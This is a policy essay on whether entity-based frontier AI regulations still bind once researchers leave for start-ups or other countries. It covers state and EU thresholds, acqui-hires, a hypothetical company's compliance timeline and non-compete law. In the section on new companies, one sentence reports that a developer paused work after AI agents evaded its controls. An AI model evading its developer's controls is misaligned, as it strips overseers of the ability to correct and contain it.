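# Researcher mobility and entity-based AI rules: do obligations follow people between firms and countries?

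## What entity-based AI rules bind, and what a departing researcher takes along

An entity-based rule places duties on an organisation because of a feature such as its research spending. American banks and insurers already work largely under rules of this kind. Some policy researchers now propose the same approach for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the few companies that build them. Such a rule might require a company to publish its safety tests, protect its technology from theft or, in the strictest versions, hold a licence before training a powerful model.

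None of these duties applies to individual researchers. A researcher can resign and soon join a developer the rule does not cover, in the same city or in another country, with years of knowledge of how the regulated company builds its systems. Governments faced versions of this problem long before AI. After the Soviet Union collapsed, foreign governments paid its weapons scientists to do civilian work. South Korea and Taiwan limit where some chip engineers may take their skills, and China controls the travel of some AI researchers. How well such measures have worked is relevant to whether duties placed on an AI company remain effective when its staff can leave.

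### Models, uses and organisations

Lawmakers can regulate frontier AI through rules on models, uses or developers. A model-based rule applies to AI models with certain properties. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, or arithmetic steps) and, after an amendment, more than $100 million of computing. A use-based rule applies when someone uses AI for a regulated purpose. Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect a person's access to jobs, loans or insurance. An entity-based rule applies to the developer as a company and can cover activities unrelated to any particular model.

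Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating the company in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their main objection to model-based rules is that training compute is a poor and worsening proxy for danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gives better answers when it spends more computation on a user's question. The much smaller o1-mini, released alongside it, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below California's compute threshold. Training compute is also becoming harder to measure. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, or the compute used in a run that fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint. Different states could reach different answers, and companies would have reason to count their compute in ways that keep them under the limit.

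Other researchers share much of this diagnosis. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes the same weakness in rules that target the scale of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pretraining as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. Proposed remedies differ. The Center for Data Innovation, a policy think tank, wants frontier laws to stay focused on models and to define them by capability, with no fixed compute threshold.

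Even a better definition of a dangerous model would leave out failures that involve no model, and these failures give a stronger argument for regulating companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that guards an algorithmic secret badly, so a foreign adversary steals it and trains its own powerful models. (An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method that makes AI training cheaper or its results better.) They also imagine a developer that fails to vet new staff, one of whom sabotages its safety systems. They liken frontier AI to banking, where a lapse in a firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast it with pharmaceuticals, where the manufacturer's later conduct seldom makes a drug that has already shipped more dangerous. Secrets and staff are thus among the things they most want regulation to address, so it matters what happens when staff go elsewhere.

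### The trigger

Every such rule needs a trigger, the condition that makes a developer a "covered developer." Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration. A legislature could change the amount, count only spending on computing, or combine several tests. They also allow hybrid triggers, in which training a single model with 10^26 FLOP, or at a computing cost of $100 million, could bring the whole company under the rule, either alone or together with a spending test.

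The wording on planned spending matters for companies founded by departing staff. A new company that raises several billion dollars could become a covered developer in its first year, before it has trained anything. A company that expects to spend $300 million would have no obligations, however accomplished its founders. American state laws on frontier AI set different thresholds, with different results for newcomers. A revenue threshold would probably exempt a young laboratory for longest, because it may do research for years before it sells much. *What counts as an AI startup*, from the venture-capital firm a16z, favours revenue for roughly that reason, though a16z has an interest in exempting start-ups from regulation.

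California's working group on frontier models, in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), cautioned against generic measures of a company, such as its number of employees, because small developers can build influential and potentially risky models. It gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. A headcount test would also cover large firms from other industries that are only trying AI out. A test that counts only AI research spending avoids much of this criticism, but the amount can be uncertain, as it is for DeepSeek. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how developers can protect their methods, notes that DeepSeek reported $5.6 million of computing for one model's final training run, excluding earlier research, while outside analysts put the company's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. DeepSeek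 could therefore fall far below a $1 billion threshold or above it, depending on which spending counts and in which year.

Self-assessment makes this harder, since a company knows its own plans better than any regulator does. The Californian group pointed to an earlier AI law in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and noncompliance was widespread.

### Why the answer to evasion does not cover resignation

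Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate that a developer might try to avoid the trigger by creating several companies and dividing its research spending among them, so that none passes the limit. They reply that the law has long dealt with such manoeuvres. Courts can disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners (veil piercing), and bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies (substantive consolidation). Labour law's integrated-enterprise test treats nominally separate firms as one employer, and banking regulators look for common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think a sham would be obvious, because few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier.

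These doctrines are a persuasive answer to accounting tricks, but each depends on a tie between companies, such as shared ownership, shared management or one firm's control of another. A researcher who resigns and joins an unrelated developer creates no such tie. The move also involves no bad faith, because the researcher never owed the duties and the old employer, which does owe them, continues to perform them. A regulator who applied all these tests would find two separate companies, with the new employer below the trigger.

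How much this matters depends on where people go. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up she co-founded, and reportedly went back to OpenAI. Moves between large laboratories do little to weaken an entity-based rule, because both employers would presumably meet the trigger. Weng's move would, if anything, put her at a more heavily regulated company. A gap in coverage opens when the new employer spends too little to meet the trigger or is outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

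Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a rule for the biggest spenders will cover too little if dangerous capability spreads until models well behind the frontier can help someone make a biological weapon. They think the rule would still be necessary, because the leading developers would pose risks of their own, but they admit that they lack "any very good answer" for everyone else. A separate entity-based rule might work while there are few developers behind the frontier, but they doubt that this would last. They warn that strict limits on possessing powerful models would endanger personal liberty and might fail without close international co-operation. The one measure they call amply justified in such a world is heavy investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Departing researchers could bring that world closer by taking methods to smaller developers, which could then use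 them without matching the spending of the laboratory that discovered them.

### What can leave with a person

Files are the easiest to recognise of the things a departing researcher might take. They include code, design documents and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run it. Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, in *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, describe a pattern alleged in many recent lawsuits, in which an employee takes material in the last days of a job, conceals the copying and moves straight to a competitor. A 2025 American indictment, cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, accuses a former employee of a large technology firm of uploading proprietary technical information and leaving to start a new company. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, warn that theft of industry secrets becomes more likely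 as advanced AI systems grow more valuable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though thefts could have gone undetected.

An employer's duty of security can protect files well, because the employer can keep weights on central servers, restrict and log access, and inspect devices when someone leaves. Some developers have publicly committed to protecting weights against insiders, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that others have made no public security commitment, so a legal duty would cover more than voluntary commitments do.

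Algorithmic secrets are harder for a firm to keep, because researchers can remember them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of the most valuable are compact enough to pass on in a casual conversation. Better methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so even a few remembered techniques can be worth a great deal. Specialists consulted by the RAND team judged that even the least capable adversaries could feasibly obtain secrets through former employees. Some of those employees may not realise that what they know is proprietary.

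A duty of security protects such secrets only in part, and mostly before the researcher leaves. An employer can divide research into compartments so that each researcher knows less of the whole, although the RAND team acknowledges that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. After a researcher leaves, the employer can use exit interviews, confidentiality agreements and the courts. Stronger protection would restrict researchers much more, and the RAND benchmarks for resisting the most capable states include travel restrictions, on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work on the protected methods. Vetting could also exclude many researchers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) observes that a double-digit percentage of researchers at AI companies are Chinese nationals and that many others would struggle to obtain a security clearance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*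 (2025), a research agenda, describes protection against the theft of algorithmic secrets as probably more neglected than the protection of weights, and it leaves open how to limit a secret's spread once it is out.

A departing researcher also takes tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by doing and by working with others, which documents do not fully convey. A researcher may know from experience when a training run is going wrong, or which attractive idea will waste a month. Physics Today's *Who owns a scientist's mind* places such know-how in a centuries-long contest over who owns ideas, in which scientists have mostly lost ground; patents that once went to the inventor by default now go to the employer. Know-how was long the most personal thing a worker brought to a job. A security department cannot lock it up, so a duty to prevent its loss would in practice be a duty to prevent the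 person from leaving. The best evidence on how well it survives a move comes from the history of weapons programmes.

A researcher's contacts may follow as well. Axios notes that research depends on trust and on teams that have long worked together, and more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that it used internal codenames to draw confidential information out of prospective hires. A duty of security covers the information in that complaint but not the hiring. Such hiring limits how well compartmentalizing information works, because several colleagues who leave for the same company can combine information that their old employer had kept separate.

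What a departing researcher takes along is worth more to some recipients than to others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a training recipe has value only to someone who has the computing power, data and engineers to use it, or who can sell it to someone who does. Some secrets also lose their value within weeks because other researchers find them independently.

### What a rule can attach to

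When a rule applies to an organisation, the duty stays with that organisation when a researcher leaves. The regulator has relatively few organisations to watch, each with an address, accounts and managers, but the rule does not cover the researcher's next employer unless that employer also meets its criteria.

A rule can instead attach to a person. Employers do this with non-compete clauses, contract terms that bar an employee from working for a rival for some time after leaving. States can go further by imposing controls that follow their citizens abroad, or by issuing exit bans, which stop named people from leaving the country. The burden falls on individuals who may have done nothing wrong, and officials must first work out whose knowledge matters.

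A rule can restrict knowledge itself, whoever holds it. A government might forbid anyone to release a particular technique to foreigners, or forbid research on it altogether. Changing employers would not free a researcher from the prohibition, at least within the same jurisdiction. However, Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators could specify dangerous algorithms in advance, and they warn that trying to do so might reveal valuable secrets to foreign adversaries.

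*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making access to the latest AI chips conditional on accepting oversight, so that a developer who refused could not accumulate enough of them for a frontier training run. A researcher who leaves a firm cannot take its data centre along, and would still have to find chips even with an excellent training method. But controlling chips becomes less effective as better methods reduce the number needed for a given level of performance, and researchers can take those methods with them.

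Comparing rules this different requires asking the same questions about each. What does the rule apply to, and what happens to the duty when a person resigns or emigrates? What could that person still take along while fully complying? Is there evidence that the rule changed where people went or what they did there, and not only that officials enforced it? What burdens did it place on the people it covered, their employers and the country that imposed it?

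## New AI companies founded by staff who left the leading laboratories

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020. The next year he founded Anthropic, now one of the largest frontier developers, with his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees. The company raised $124 million in May 2021 and $580 million a year later, and released its first model, Claude, in March 2023. If California's present law on frontier developers had existed then, Anthropic would almost certainly have had no obligations under it before that release, because its training runs were too small and it had hardly any revenue.

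Later founders raised money faster, though not all of them released a model as soon. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral AI in Paris in spring 2023, raised €105 million within weeks and released a well-regarded small model that September. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and they announced that they would sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. The company had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 but had not released a model. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and raised $2 billion that July. Its first product, a service for adapting other developers' open models, came out in October.

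More founders followed in 2026. *Top researchers leave tech giants to launch their own start-ups* (TechCentral.ie, April 2026) listed several companies with founders from large laboratories, including Periodic Labs, which automates laboratory work, and Humans&, which explores reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ineffable Intelligence, which also works on reinforcement learning, had just raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. According to TechCentral.ie, investors value such founders because they have learned at the leading laboratories what works at scale. A rule on their old employer cannot stop them from taking this tacit knowledge with them.

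Two of the year's newest companies want AI agents to do much of the research. *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Mirendil started in June with $200 million and added $1 billion in November. Its chief executive, Behnam Neyshabur, once co-led a team at Google DeepMind, and *Mirendil’s $1 Billion Series A Tests Whether Small Teams Can Run Frontier* (Chen) describes the founders as former Anthropic researchers. Discovery Loop has a similar aim, and Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, announced in August that he was leaving to found it with three other Google veterans. CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* reports that the company raised that amount in its first round in December. Discovery Loop had 43 people and said its agents had already run more than 5,000 automated loops to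 improve its models and infrastructure.

Other founders are aiming at narrower markets. Miles Wang left OpenAI in July 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* that he was in talks to raise $200 million for a drug-discovery company that had no name or product yet. In August, Sunil (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI chief product officer seeks a valuation* that Kevin Weil, who had held that post, was seeking a valuation of at least $750 million for a science company. TypeSafe AI, which a former OpenAI researcher co-founded in 2024, released its first model about two years later. Infobae's *Una startup de IA que ni cumple un mes alcanzó una valuación* (2026) reports that the company's latest round was $870 million. Such companies may never train a large general-purpose model, in which case there would be little reason for rules on frontier developers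 to cover them.

None of this coverage links a founder's departure to the training pauses of 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks, and in September it paused more work on its most capable models after agents had evaded its controls. Mirendil had launched and Wang had left before either announcement, and Dean left a company other than OpenAI. Infobae reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn for allegedly misusing confidential information, which they deny, but it mentions no new company. A long pause might still give researchers a reason to move to a developer that had not paused, but a few months is too short to tell.

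### Acqui-hires and the company left behind

Some founders return to a large company and bring their staff with them. In an acqui-hire, a firm hires a company's key people, often with a licence to its technology, without buying the company. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff, including co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who had earlier co-founded DeepMind. It reportedly paid about $650 million, largely for a licence to Inflection's models. That August, Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, reportedly worth $2.7 billion, which brought back Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left Google in 2021 to found the company. Shazeer's move to OpenAI in July 2026 was his third change of employer in five years, and only the first took him to a company small enough to fall outside most rules on frontier developers.

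Amazon followed the same pattern with Adept in June 2024, as did Google with the coding company Windsurf in July 2025. Chu (2025), in *Why The AI Race Hinges On Elite Talent*, explains that lawyers treat these deals as a separate category because they often fall outside the usual forms of merger and may not trigger the contract terms that protect investors when a company changes hands. Investors may recover some money, but they can be left with shares in a company that has lost the people it needed to succeed. Some investors now demand a right to approve such deals, or treat them as a sale when dividing the proceeds.

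An acqui-hire usually brings researchers under more entity-based regulation, because the buyer is likely to be a covered developer already. The company left behind is a harder case. Inflection turned to business customers under a new chief executive, and Character.AI kept running its chatbots. Neither would have had enough revenue to face the heavier duties in today's state laws. A larger company in the same position would keep its models and its obligations, including protecting unreleased model weights and following its published safety plan, even if the people who wrote the plan had left.

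A company that loses its staff might also see its duties lapse while its models are still dangerous. California's heavier duties depend on revenue in the preceding calendar year. A company that earned $600 million in 2027 and then lost its staff and customers would keep those duties through 2028, but they could end in January 2029 while it still held its model weights.

Competition law has adapted further than AI law to staff moves between companies. In September 2024, Britain's competition authority decided that it could review Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence, as a merger, although it then cleared the deal. It treated the team and its know-how as something one company can acquire from another. A safety regulator with the same power could ask whether a covered developer's obligations should move with its team.

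### The thresholds now in law

California's SB 53 sets one threshold for training compute and another for revenue. *California SB 53* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's public archive, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A foundation model is trained on broad data, has general output and can be adapted to many tasks. The FLOP count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

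Most of the important duties fall only on large frontier developers. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which must cover the security of unreleased weights and the dangers of using models internally. They must also regularly send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state. A smaller frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblower protections. The law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one does not face these fines if it ignores its duties.

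The definition of a foundation model could exempt some well-funded newcomers, however much they spend. TypeSafe's model, Jev, uses the same basic design as a language model but produces probabilities for software to act on instead of text. TypeSafe could argue that Jev's output is not general enough to meet the definition.

New York and Illinois adopted the same two thresholds, and their laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement from that date, but they don't have to publish a safety plan or undergo a yearly independent audit until 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the audit as the main difference from the other two states' laws.

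The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have been more likely to cover a new laboratory founded by experienced researchers, because it tested developers' spending instead of their revenue. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that it covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) adds that it also counted models made by distillation, in which a developer transfers the abilities of a large model into a smaller one. The legislature later replaced the spending test with a revenue test.

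The European Union's AI Act attaches its duties to a model and the company that supplies it. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives 10^23 FLOP as the reference level for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and 10^25 for those with systemic risk, which carry the strictest duties. The 10^25 figure is a tenth of the American one. EY (2025) notes that the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria that include its performance and how widely people use it. This power could cover an unusually capable model from a small team, if the Commission knew about it.

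Europe is also stricter on timing. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a supplier two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the threshold, or after the supplier learns that it will. A company usually knows the size of a training run in advance, so notice can fall due before training ends. But the Act covers only models placed on the European market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act excludes models used for research and development before that stage. A laboratory that does not release its model can therefore avoid the lower threshold.

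### Successors, affiliates and former staff

None of the three state laws makes a company responsible because its founders used to work for a covered developer. They do count affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors, but the statute requires control, which a small shareholding would not normally give. Google has invested in Mirendil, and its parent Alphabet in Discovery Loop, each as one of many investors. If a large technology company did gain control of such a start-up, the large company's revenue would count, and the start-up could become a large frontier developer even with no sales of its own.

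The disclosure requirements in New York and Illinois come closest to a rule on successor companies. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement when ownership of a frontier model changes. A privately owned developer must also list anyone who held 5 percent or more of the company or its predecessors in the past five years. Illinois has similar provisions. A founder who sold a large stake on leaving could appear in the old company's filing, but that would impose no duty on the new company. An acqui-hire with a non-exclusive licence would not obviously require a new statement, since the models keep the same owner. Even if every senior researcher left, the developer might not have to report it, although the departure of the person named as the regulator's contact would probably count as a change.

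Both states define a "person" to include an individual or a group of people acting together, so a team of former colleagues could be a frontier developer without forming a company. The team would still have to begin training a model above 10^26 FLOP, so the definition of a frontier developer does not cover researchers who are only planning a laboratory or running smaller experiments.

Under European law, people who build on someone else's model become suppliers themselves only if their changes use more than a third of the computing that went into the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Departing researchers could make many useful improvements to an open model and stay below that threshold. California's definition also appears to exclude them, because it refers to computing that the developer itself used or intends to use.

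### An invented company, year by year

Suppose twenty researchers leave a covered developer and found a company on 1 January 2027, with operations in all three states. It spends $300 million in 2027 and $1.2 billion in 2028, and has no revenue. In July 2027 it begins training a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. On 1 April 2028 it begins a second run, which uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP at a steady pace over four months. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the $1 billion spending trigger in the table as an illustration.

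| Trigger | When it first covers the company | Time uncovered | What the company then owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 FLOP, with a European release planned | Around July 2027, once it knows the first run will pass the threshold | About 6 months | Notice to the Commission, then the duties for systemic-risk models |
| EU, 10^25 FLOP, with the model kept in-house | Not in 2027 or 2028 | At least 24 months | Nothing |
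| $1 billion of research spending, including planned spending | January 2028 | 12 months | Whatever the legislature chose to require |
| California, New York and Illinois, 10^26 FLOP | 1 April 2028 | 15 months | Incident reports, basic model reports and limits on misleading statements |
| The same three states, 10^26 FLOP and $500 million of revenue | Not in 2027 or 2028 | At least 24 months | A published safety plan and risk assessments, plus audits in Illinois |

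Small differences in wording would change some of these dates. California and New York refer to the computing a developer "intends to use," so their lighter duties begin with the second run. Illinois covers anyone who "initiates the training" of a frontier model but does not mention intent, so the company might argue that it had no such model until the run passed 10^26 FLOP, around 1 June. The spending trigger depends on the company having a plan in January 2028. If the founders raise the extra money only in May, coverage begins in May. A rule that counted only the previous year's spending would not apply until January 2029, after both models were finished.

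The heavier state duties could be years away. If the company finally earned $600 million in 2029, it would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2030, three years after its founding. Its first Illinois audit would be due about three months later. Under New York's original law, the company would probably have faced the full set of duties during 2028, because a training run of that size would likely cost more than $100 million in computing. The revenue test therefore lengthens the gap by more than a year even if sales come quickly, and the gap would last indefinitely if they never came.

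California's legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions every year. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that they will be covered, which favours triggers based on planned computing or spending over one based on last year's sales.

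### Does the gap matter?

The reassuring view is that regulators will notice a new company before it can do much at the frontier, because it will first have to raise and spend so much money. Chu writes that training large models and running experiments costs more than most start-ups can sustain, and that many struggle to get the computing power they need. The acqui-hires fit this account, since founders with excellent reputations and large funding rounds still chose to join a bigger company. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models so far were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so a newcomer that trained one would be hard to overlook.

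This reasoning is strongest for rules triggered by spending. Mirendil raised $1.2 billion within five months of its launch, so a rule that counted planned spending could cover a company like it in its first or second year. The reasoning is much weaker for the current state laws, which do not impose their heavier duties until a company has revenue. The founders of Safe Superintelligence deliberately put off revenue, and investors have shown that they will finance a laboratory for years without it.

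The opposing view is that a new company is least prepared during the period when the rules don't yet cover it. It is hiring quickly, and it may have few security staff and no settled procedures. Its founders' knowledge of their old employer's methods is also at its freshest. Even if nobody stole a file, that knowledge makes the company an attractive target for anyone who wants those methods and finds the larger laboratory too well defended.

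Better methods could also make a small run more dangerous than its size suggests. The RAND study reported that computing needs had halved every eight months. If that rate continued and the founders knew the best current methods, the invented company's first model, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, would roughly match one that had needed 10^26 FLOP eight months earlier. The earlier model would count as a frontier model under the American laws, but the new one would not. Some valuable research needs far less computing than either model.

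Automated research makes the comparison more worrying, because a small staff may achieve more and have less time to supervise the work. California requires large frontier developers to assess the risks of using their own models internally, including the chance that a model will get around human oversight. A company of 43 people whose agents work on improving its models is an obvious candidate for that duty, but it is exempt unless it or a controlling owner has $500 million of revenue. The claims for this way of working are still unproven. Inc. Russia reports Dean's statement that his staff are, on some measures, at least ten times as productive as colleagues at his team's previous employers, but also notes that there is no evidence of a system that can develop stronger generations of AI entirely by itself.

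There is no public evidence that a start-up of this kind has caused a serious accident or leaked a dangerous method. The most capable models are still at the large developers, so regulators' time is probably better spent there. But the duties that would matter most for a young laboratory are securing model weights, assessing internal use and reporting incidents, and these would cost little relative to the budget of a company with $1 billion in the bank. A trigger based on money raised or spent would impose them a year or more before the present laws would, if those laws ever applied.

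### Leaving the country

A company that dislikes American rules might try to move abroad. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the executive branch could stop it without new legislation. Moving controlled AI chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company keeps them, and the president can tighten export controls. The president can also use emergency economic powers to freeze assets and block transactions that involve foreign interests. A frontier company would need to move millions of chips, whereas smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time. It would also lose access to American investors and to any bank that wanted to do business in the United States. The move would be impossible to hide because it would involve hundreds or thousands of staff.

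Almost none of this applies when twenty people resign. They take no chips, don't need to transfer a company, and attract little attention if they leave a few at a time. Redwood Research accepts that the measures it describes would probably not stop individuals from leaving with their own money, but argues that the expertise they could memorise is "probably insufficient to compete with other US-based companies."

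That is a reasonable answer to the question of whether a company could abandon its American assets and remain at the frontier, but staff who move do not have to rebuild everything from memory. They can join an established foreign developer that already has data centres, money and engineers, and contribute only the methods it lacks. They also do not have to overtake the American leaders to make a rule less effective, because a developer a year behind could still build a model that American regulators would want tested.

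Moving abroad does not by itself take a developer outside these laws. Crowell & Moring read the state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that suppliers based outside the European Union must appoint a representative there before they put a general-purpose model on its market. A foreign laboratory that hires these researchers would therefore face some of the same rules if it sold to Americans or Europeans, but not if it kept its models private or sold them only elsewhere. In that case, its main remaining obstacle would be the supply of chips, which American export controls can restrict whoever works there.

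## Non-compete and trade-secret law in California, Michigan and Britain

In an English case of 1414, an employer asked a judge to stop a former employee, a dyer, from working in the same town for six months, and the judge threatened the employer with jail. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, recount that courts began to enforce non-compete agreements only as the craft guilds declined and industry grew, and then only where the terms were reasonable. If modern non-compete agreements could keep a researcher's knowledge inside a licensed developer, a licensing law would hardly need rules about people.

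### What an employer can enforce

An American non-compete clause usually lasts one or two years. A confidentiality agreement lets the employee work anywhere but forbids them to reveal the old employer's secrets. Many employers want both, because breaches of confidentiality are hard to detect or prove, whereas anyone can find out where a researcher now works. British employers often add a long notice period and may put the employee on "garden leave", paying them to stay at home. The employee cannot start work for a rival during that time because they are still employed.

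American courts have also sometimes blocked a move without a non-compete. Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, an employer argues that a former employee could not do the new job without using the employer's secrets. In the best-known case, a federal appeals court in 1995 upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager from taking a job at Quaker Oats for several months. A California appeals court rejected the doctrine in 2002. Congress also limited it in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets companies sue over stolen secrets in federal court.

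| Restriction | California | Britain | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compete clause | Void, with exceptions such as the sale of a business | Enforceable if reasonable | No general ban; state law decides |
| Garden leave | Doubtful if it stops someone from quitting to join a rival | Enforceable within reason | Left to the states |
| Confidentiality duty | Enforceable, unless so broad that it works as a non-compete | Enforceable for trade secrets, but not for ordinary skill | Owners of trade secrets can sue |
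| Inevitable disclosure | Rejected | No general doctrine | A judge may not bar someone from a job under the 2016 Act |

California's ban on non-competes dates from the nineteenth century, and the state's courts apply it to people who arrive from elsewhere. *Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) describes a case in which an employee of a Maryland firm took a job in California and the judge refused to enforce the non-compete. Employers cannot avoid the ban by writing another state's law into the contract.

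The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, tried to extend a similar ban to the whole country in 2024. A federal court in Texas ruled that it lacked the authority, and in September 2025 the FTC voted 3–1 to drop its appeals. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson objected that the rule would have cancelled thirty million existing contracts and overridden the laws of all fifty states. The agency now intends to challenge individual agreements, according to Gibson Dunn's *Trump FTC Abandons Non-Compete Clause Rule, Prioritizes Enforcement Actions* (2025). A researcher's freedom to move therefore depends heavily on the state. Florida courts, for example, often order people not to compete, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *The FTC’s Non-Compete Saga Comes to an End*.

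British governments have considered reforming non-compete law several times without legislating. According to Blake Morgan's *Non-compete clauses in employment contracts under review*, ministers consulted in 2020 on making employers pay for the period of restriction, then in 2023 proposed a three-month cap that never became law. The Department for Business and Trade reopened the question in its 2025 *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts*, and the consultation closed in February 2026. The law does not appear to have changed since.

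### The Michigan experiment

Economists find it hard to measure the effects of non-competes because states that enforce them differ in many other ways from states that don't. Michigan accidentally provided an unusually clean test. A 1905 statute had made non-competes void. In March 1985 the legislature passed an antitrust reform that repealed the statute, apparently without noticing its clause on employment. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis did not mention non-competes, and two Michigan lawyers who were practising at the time told Marx, Strumsky and Fleming that they knew of no campaign for the change. Two years later the legislature required non-competes to be reasonable and applied the rule retroactively to 1985.

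Many Michigan employees had probably already signed non-compete clauses, since firms often use them even where courts will not enforce them. A later study found them at 58 percent of large listed companies in California. Old contracts in Michigan would have become enforceable as soon as the law changed, and articles in the state's bar journal alerted lawyers to the change.

Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patent records to track inventors' moves between employers. They compared the change in Michigan after 1985 with the change in other states that still refused to enforce non-competes, a method known as difference-in-differences. This should cancel out anything that affected all these states equally, such as a national recession. They also adjusted for changes in the car industry, which dominated Michigan's economy. Inventors in Michigan became less likely to change employers relative to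 those in the comparison states. The drop was steeper for people whose skills were specific to their firm and for specialists in narrow technical fields. Such specialists, including many researchers who train frontier models, have fewer places to go that are not competitors.

Marx, Singh and Fleming later studied whether some inventors had left Michigan to escape non-compete clauses. They used patent records from 1975 to 2005 to reconstruct the careers of 540,780 inventors, and counted a move when an inventor's next patent showed both a new employer and a new state. Their main analysis covered 23,351 patents filed between 1975 and 1996 by inventors active before the reform. In it, they matched Michigan inventors with similar ones in ten states that did not enforce non-competes, including California, Washington and Minnesota.

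| Share of patents showing a move to a non-enforcing state | Before the reform | After the reform | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.24% | 0.32% | 1.35 |
| Comparison states | 0.20% | 0.13% | 0.68 |

Emigration from Michigan roughly doubled relative to the comparison states. The effect was larger in a regression that held other characteristics constant, where the predicted chance of a move rose about sevenfold in Michigan, from 0.04 to 0.31 percent, and by a factor of 1.6 elsewhere. Moves to states that enforced non-competes fell, which is hard to explain if Michigan's economy was simply driving people away.

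Marx and colleagues' result held when they excluded moves to California, and when they dropped either Michigan's declining industries or the industries growing fastest elsewhere. They found no significant effect when they treated Ohio as if it had changed its law, or when they looked at transfers within the same company, which a non-compete would not affect. False reform dates of 1984 and 1986 also gave no significant effect, although the estimates were positive and about half the size of the estimate for the actual date.

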